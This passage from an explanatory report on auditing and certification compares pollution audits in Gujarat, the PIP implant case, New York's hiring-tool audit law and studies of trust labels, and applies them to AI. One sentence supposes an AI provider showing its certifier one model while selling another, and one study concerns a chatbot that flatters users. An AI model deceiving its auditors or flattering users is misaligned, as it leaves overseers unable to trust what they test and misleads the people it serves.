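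The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more technical help with reviewing audits. It declined to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations without them. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to expect stricter enforcement. Both accounts come from firms that sell compliance services to employers and so benefit when employers are worried. The department's refusal to search for violations suggests that an employer that publishes nothing still faces little risk of enforcement.

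### The breast implants that passed

An auditor can also fail by checking the wrong thing. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which European law places in the highest risk class for medical devices. PIP needed a notified body to approve its quality system before it could sell the implants in the EU, and it chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

In 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet the required standard. The implants may have affected some 300,000 women in 65 countries, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*. Because PIP went bankrupt, many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

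Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) describes how TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance and did not examine the finished implants or PIP's business records. It said that PIP had deceived it with false documents. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone.

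Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). But they had to act on any evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

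National courts reached different conclusions about TÜV Rheinland's liability. A month before the EU ruling, a court in Toulon had ordered the company to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 claimants, €60 million in total. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. DW notes that courts in dozens of other cases had found TÜV not liable for faulty devices.

PIP's choice of certifier may have mattered, since a manufacturer with something to hide has a reason to avoid an inquisitive certifier. But the case doesn't show that TÜV Rheinland falsified anything to please a client. An auditor assigned at random, paid by the state and given the same list of checks could have missed the silicone too. The EU's medical device regulation now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples of the products.

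An AI provider that shows its certifier one model and sells another would be doing much the same as PIP. Testing the version customers are using, without notice, would be the equivalent of testing an implant from a hospital shelf.

### Do reputation and lawsuits keep paid auditors honest?

Defenders of the usual arrangement say that an auditor's reputation is its main asset. If investors or customers stop believing its reports, firms will stop paying for them, and if it is careless, the people it has harmed can sue. Defenders think these penalties make it unnecessary for a government to assign auditors.

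Duflo and colleagues found in related work that, even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge somewhat more. But this premium did not keep reports accurate under the old system, because most plants wanted a pass at the lowest price. The plants' customers did not read the audits, and the regulator knew the reports were unreliable but still let plants choose their own auditors.

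The conflict of interest remains even when a few well-known auditors serve an informed market, where reputation should work better. Credit ratings come from such a market, since investors read them closely and a few agencies dominate the business. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A large AI developer may be a more important client to its auditor than any single company was to a rating agency.

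The PIP case gives little support to the idea that liability works as a deterrent. The courts took years to decide what the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, owed to patients, and then disagreed. Liability can change an auditor's behaviour only if the auditor expects to pay, and TÜV Rheinland could reasonably have doubted that it would. Even the Toulon judgment could only compensate women who already had the implants.

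An auditor that produces a poor report risks little under New York's Local Law 144, because the law's fines fall on employers and job seekers cannot sue under it. The threat of discrimination lawsuits may also discourage employers from publishing accurate reports that show bias.

Reputation and liability probably restrain the worst conduct, and none of these cases shows what paid auditors would do without those restraints. But false reports were routine in Gujarat even though the state could already ban auditors who filed them.

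### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Remedy | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assign auditors | Part of the package that worked in Gujarat | Needs enough competent auditors |
| Pay from a central fund | Part of the same package | Firms can still shop for a lenient auditor if they choose who does the work |
| Rotate auditors | Gujarat already limited an auditor to three years in a row at a plant, and false reports were common | The next auditor has the same incentives |
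| Re-test a sample | Part of the package, with some separate evidence of an effect | Needs a result that a second tester can reproduce |
| Pay a bonus for accuracy | Part of the package in the second year; reported pollution jumped when it began | Rewards agreement with the re-tester, who may be wrong |
| Publish the scope and results | The New York Comptroller found potential violations by reading published audits | Employers may publish only good results |
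| Penalise false reports | Existed on paper in Gujarat and did not prevent them | Has little effect unless someone checks |

Rotating auditors is popular because it sounds strict. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making it compulsory for company audits in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. A new auditor may notice what the old one overlooked, but if the client picks the replacement, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work. Gujarat's rotation rule was not enough, though nobody knows how much worse the reports would have been without it.

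Deterring false reports depends on both the size of the penalty and how often reports are re-tested. Suppose a false report is worth $10,000 to an auditor in future business. If an oversight body re-tests one report in five and always recognises a false one, any penalty above $50,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average. If it re-tests one in 100, the penalty has to exceed $1 million, which could bankrupt a small firm. Re-testing one report in five would miss a single false report 80% of the time, but an auditor who files ten false reports has only an 11% chance of escaping all the re-tests.

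The proposed federal clearinghouse for AI audits would assign auditors and collect their fees, which corresponds to two parts of the Gujarat package. The experiment is a good reason to try this, but not to expect those two changes alone to cut false reports by 80%.

The industry's own proposals tend not to change who pays the auditor. The White House accord calls for independent assessments of AI developers' safeguards but doesn't define independence. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system, and the article discloses that the firm sells such services. She is right that a firm's judgment of a safeguard it helped design should not be trusted without further scrutiny.

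Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent quality reviews. These measures would benefit established, accredited firms like hers, and the developer could still choose and pay its assessor. Gujarat's auditors already needed science or engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years, so qualifications alone are not enough. Independent review is the most promising of her proposals, provided that the reviewer repeats some of the measurements instead of only rereading the assessor's file.

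### What would carry over to AI

A second auditor can check some AI audits by repeating the measurement, as with a pollution reading. For example, recalculating a hiring tool's selection-rate ratio from the same applications should give the same number. But if both auditors use a spreadsheet from the employer, neither will notice if someone has deleted unfavorable cases. The engineering colleges in Gujarat took their own samples from the chimney. An AI auditor would similarly need to get the records directly from the tool's logs or run its own applications through the tool.

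It is much harder to re-test a judgement about whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon. Two careful evaluators may honestly disagree, so a bonus for agreement would reward auditors for guessing what the re-tester will conclude. Even simple measurements can be compared only if both testers examine the same version of the model, so the re-test has to follow quickly or use an archived copy.

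Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second, but few organisations can examine the largest AI models. Each also has to spend time learning how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this initial learning takes a lot of time, as in financial auditing. An official body could assign an AI auditor for, say, three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it over its findings.

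These obstacles are much smaller for hiring tools. New York could require every large employer to declare whether software scores its applicants, whatever weight recruiters give the score. The city could then assign auditors, charge employers a flat fee and recalculate a fifth of the ratios from the original records. The audits would still not cover age, disability or whether the tool chooses good workers until the city changed the law to require it.

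## Do audits and certificates lead people to trust the right systems?

Even an honest and competent audit achieves little if its readers ignore or misread the result. An outside audit or certificate may leave their trust unchanged, or raise it for good and bad systems alike. Researchers have often studied whether labels raise trust, but rarely whether they help people trust the better systems.

### What people say about assurance

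Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. While 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 54% were wary. When asked about eight assurance mechanisms, such as accuracy monitoring and human override, 83% agreed that these would make them more willing to trust a system. Assurance by an independent third party came last of the eight, at 74%. The right to keep one's data out of the system came first, at 86%. (KPMG, which sells assurance, paid for part of the survey, but the university's researchers ran it independently.)

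These answers are weak evidence of what people would do, because nobody had to choose between a certified tool and a cheaper or faster one. Large majorities endorsed all eight mechanisms, so some people may have been approving of anything that sounded responsible. Use of AI can also rise while trust in it falls. In 17 countries that the team surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% in 2022 to 67% in 2024, while their trust in it fell noticeably in ten of those countries.

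*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 Swiss adults about a specific label. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the certification label and rated the same systems again as if they had it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. For hiring, willingness to use the system rose from 36 to 64.

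No control group rated the systems twice without a label, so some of the increase may have come from participants reading about a label and guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The label, the Swiss "Digital Trust Label", covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Interviewees noticed that it gave no accuracy figures, and some worried that it could encourage "blind trust".

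### Experiments that vary the label

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. One group had a software adviser with no information about its quality, a second had software with a TÜV certificate, a third had software with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

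Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust in the software. Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000 respectively, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with the proof having any effect from lowering the average investment by about €3,000 to raising it by about €12,000, so a useful effect on behaviour remains possible.

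Participants then learned how their investment had done over five years. Those whose adviser had made 10% a year rated it 4.9 out of 7 for dependability, compared with 3.4 among those whose adviser had lost 3% a year. The researchers had told them that market conditions were partly responsible. One investment result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, but it affected people far more than a proof did.

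The experiment used imaginary money, and its descriptions were unusually frank. The description of the TÜV certificate also stated that the certificate did not ensure that the software worked correctly, which may have made it less appealing.

By contrast, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found large effects. In the experiment, 100 people rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants, most of which had a red, yellow or green trustworthiness label. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the level on the label.

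Differences in experimental design may explain much of this disagreement. Pfeuffer's participants saw many products with different labels, and Scharowski's saw the same system with and without a label, so the label stood out in both studies. Each of Tausch's participants saw only one adviser. A hospital comparing five scan-reading tools is more like Pfeuffer's participants, while a patient who encounters only the tool the hospital bought is more like Tausch's.

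The issuer matters too. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that AI seals generally did not change trust, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, although they understood these the least. In Scharowski's survey, 49% wanted the government to award the label, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

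A label may also do less to raise trust in a system that people already trust. *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, by Adam, Lins and colleagues, reports an online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. Certificates made websites seem more trustworthy only if people already had doubts about them. Above a certain level of trust, certificates had no significant effect on perceived trustworthiness and did not lead more people to register. Scharowski's results fit this pattern, since trust rose more for the high-stakes uses, where it had started lower.

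People can also change their opinion of a system without changing how they respond to it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery or its effects slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of returning to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. Although the study tested warnings rather than certificates, it is a good reason to measure what people do as well as what they say.

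### Does trust follow quality?

None of these experiments shows whether labels lead people to better systems. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random to products that did not exist, so the results show that people believe labels regardless of what they are based on. The artificial market described at the start is a rare exception. Accuracy labels helped people avoid bad systems there, but the experiment was designed so that the labels were always true.

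How well a label helps people trust the right systems depends on how much more often good systems get it than bad ones. Suppose that a label raises trust by 9 points, as in Scharowski's high-stakes cases, and that 90% of good systems and 30% of bad ones have it. Average trust then rises by 8.1 points for good systems and 2.7 for bad ones, so the gap grows by 5.4 points. If providers can retake the test and show only a pass, as in the earlier example of selective publication, the gap grows by only about 3 points. If every system gets the label, trust rises by 9 points for all of them, and people are no better at telling good systems from bad.

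A label can even make matters worse. In the 2000s, the American company TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that many websites displayed. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, compared sites with and without the seal, using automated tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. It reported that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little checking, so the seal was easy to get, and it was most useful to sites that had reason to worry about how trustworthy they looked. The seal concerned privacy practices, so a site could in principle follow its privacy policy and still send spam, but few shoppers would have made that distinction. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

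Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow label, so if labels are voluntary, a provider that expects a red label can do better by not applying. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a buyer cannot tell whether an unlabelled product failed its audit or never had one.

### The case for certifying outcomes

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a certificate based on what systems do in practice. It distinguishes responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns real-world results that outsiders can verify. A company might have an ethics board, a risk register and regular training, and still sell a hiring tool that doesn't benefit applicants.

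They attribute the lack of well-founded trust to three gaps:

- Buyers cannot tell careful companies from those that merely sound careful, so care earns no reward. This is Akerlof's market for lemons again. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that they cite, 73% thought that companies with better AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.
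- Testers mostly examine models and their outputs before release, rather than the effects of a system in the place where people use it.
- Evaluations look for harm and rarely ask whether a system does enough good to justify its risks.

The paper compares ten existing laws, standards and labels. None of them requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The paper rates only the Digital Trust Label, the one in Scharowski's study, as a "strong" signal to the market.

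Under the proposal, an independent body would certify deployed systems at several levels. The lowest level would use evidence that many responsible companies already have, such as safety tests and incident records. Each higher level would require better evidence of benefit, much as a randomised trial counts for more than an expert's opinion in medicine.

One of the three objections the paper answers is that companies cannot yet measure everything the standards would require. The paper argues that frontier developers already produce much of the evidence and that the standards can become stricter as measurement improves. This is less convincing for a small maker of hiring software, which may have no data on how the people its tool selected performed on the job. Proving benefit is also harder than proving accuracy, because somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

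The paper argues that voluntary certificates and regulation are complementary, since the law sets a minimum and certification can reward companies that exceed it while legislation catches up. This is its reply to those who may prefer regulation.

The last objection is that buyers may not care about certificates, and the paper concedes that a certificate nobody uses would have little commercial effect. It therefore recommends that insurers, investors, regulators and purchasing rules take certificates into account. There is a precedent in American business software, where large customers began to demand a security audit called SOC 2 from their suppliers although no law required it. Relying on institutions also fits the experiments, which give little reason to expect a patient or job applicant to act on a certificate. A purchasing department that compares several products has more time and expertise,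 but whether it would choose better systems is untested.

### Rituals of verification

The accounting scholar Michael Power would probably have doubted that such a scheme could stay focused on outcomes. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) examines how auditing spread through British public life, including hospitals and universities. Checking the work itself is difficult and expensive, so auditors tend to check an organisation's system for controlling the work. The organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors want. This ritual comforts everyone involved, but they may find out little from it about whether patients recover or students learn. When something goes wrong, people usually call for more auditing.

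Audits that examine a company's processes can become a ritual, as they did at the breast-implant maker PIP. Most of the checks that researchers matched to the EU's AI Act also examine processes. A certificate based on outcomes could become a ritual too, if companies learned to improve the certified number while neglecting everything else.

But auditing does not have to work this way, as Gujarat's pollution audits showed once plants no longer chose their auditors and engineers re-tested some of the readings. Power's critique is a good reason to measure the outcome that matters and re-test a sample, but not to give up on audits. The critique remains strongest where nobody has a good measure of the outcome, as with human oversight.

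### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), by Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, argues that the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Under the Act, a system may go on sale once its provider or an outside assessor has judged its remaining risks acceptable. That is a yes-or-no decision by experts, whereas trust comes in degrees, varies between people and changes with experience. Trust also depends on the institution using the system. Someone might reasonably trust a benefits algorithm at one agency and distrust the same software at another that ignores appeals.

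The EU may be unable to engineer public trust through audits and certificates, and people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are. For example, the people who judge a hiring tool's risks acceptable are rarely the applicants who bear those risks.

There is a good case for the Act's threshold. Any safety law has to set one, and a regulator can keep the worst products off the market even though it cannot ask every citizen how much they trust each lift or scanner. The Act also requires monitoring after release, so the decision is not entirely a one-off. But this doesn't justify presenting the CE mark as proof that a system deserves trust, particularly since most providers of listed systems will award it to themselves.

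The July 2026 proposal partly addresses the objection. Its levels allow for degrees of quality, and the communities a system affects would help define what counts as a benefit. But a single grade can still hide disagreements. For example, an employer and a rejected applicant may reasonably want different things from the same hiring tool.

### What a certificate should say

People often read more into a label than its issuer intended. Tausch and colleagues cite older research on a seal that covered a website's business and security practices but led shoppers to expect better products. Only two of Scharowski's 12 interviewees thought the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. The label's "reliability" criteria include keeping the service running, but a patient could easily take the word to mean that the diagnosis is right.

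To avoid such mistakes, a certificate should state five things. The figures below are invented for the supermarket's CV-screening tool.

| Item | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3.2, with a fingerprint of the model | Assuming that the result covers version 3.3 |
| Use | Shortlisting for shop-floor jobs at this chain, with a recruiter making the final decision | Using the tool to choose warehouse managers |
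| Scope and result | Women's selection rate was 0.90 times men's (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.96), from 3,500 applicants of each sex | Reading "certified" as "fair in every respect" |
| Date | Applications from January to March 2028; expires in March 2029 or at the next update | Relying on a result after the tool or the applicants have changed |
| Exclusions | No test for bias by age or disability, or of whether the tool picks good workers | Treating an untested property as a passed test |

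Few applicants will read a table like this, so the most important exclusion should also appear on any short label. An employer that advertised the tool as "certified" would have to add "for equal selection of women and men only". The addition may make the certificate less persuasive, as TÜV's disclaimer may have done in the investment experiment, but it would reduce people's trust in properties nobody has tested.

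The certificate should also name the issuer and whoever paid for the assessment, and link to a public register where a buyer can check that it is still valid. If the register also listed failed and withdrawn assessments, a buyer could tell a tool that had failed from one that nobody had examined.
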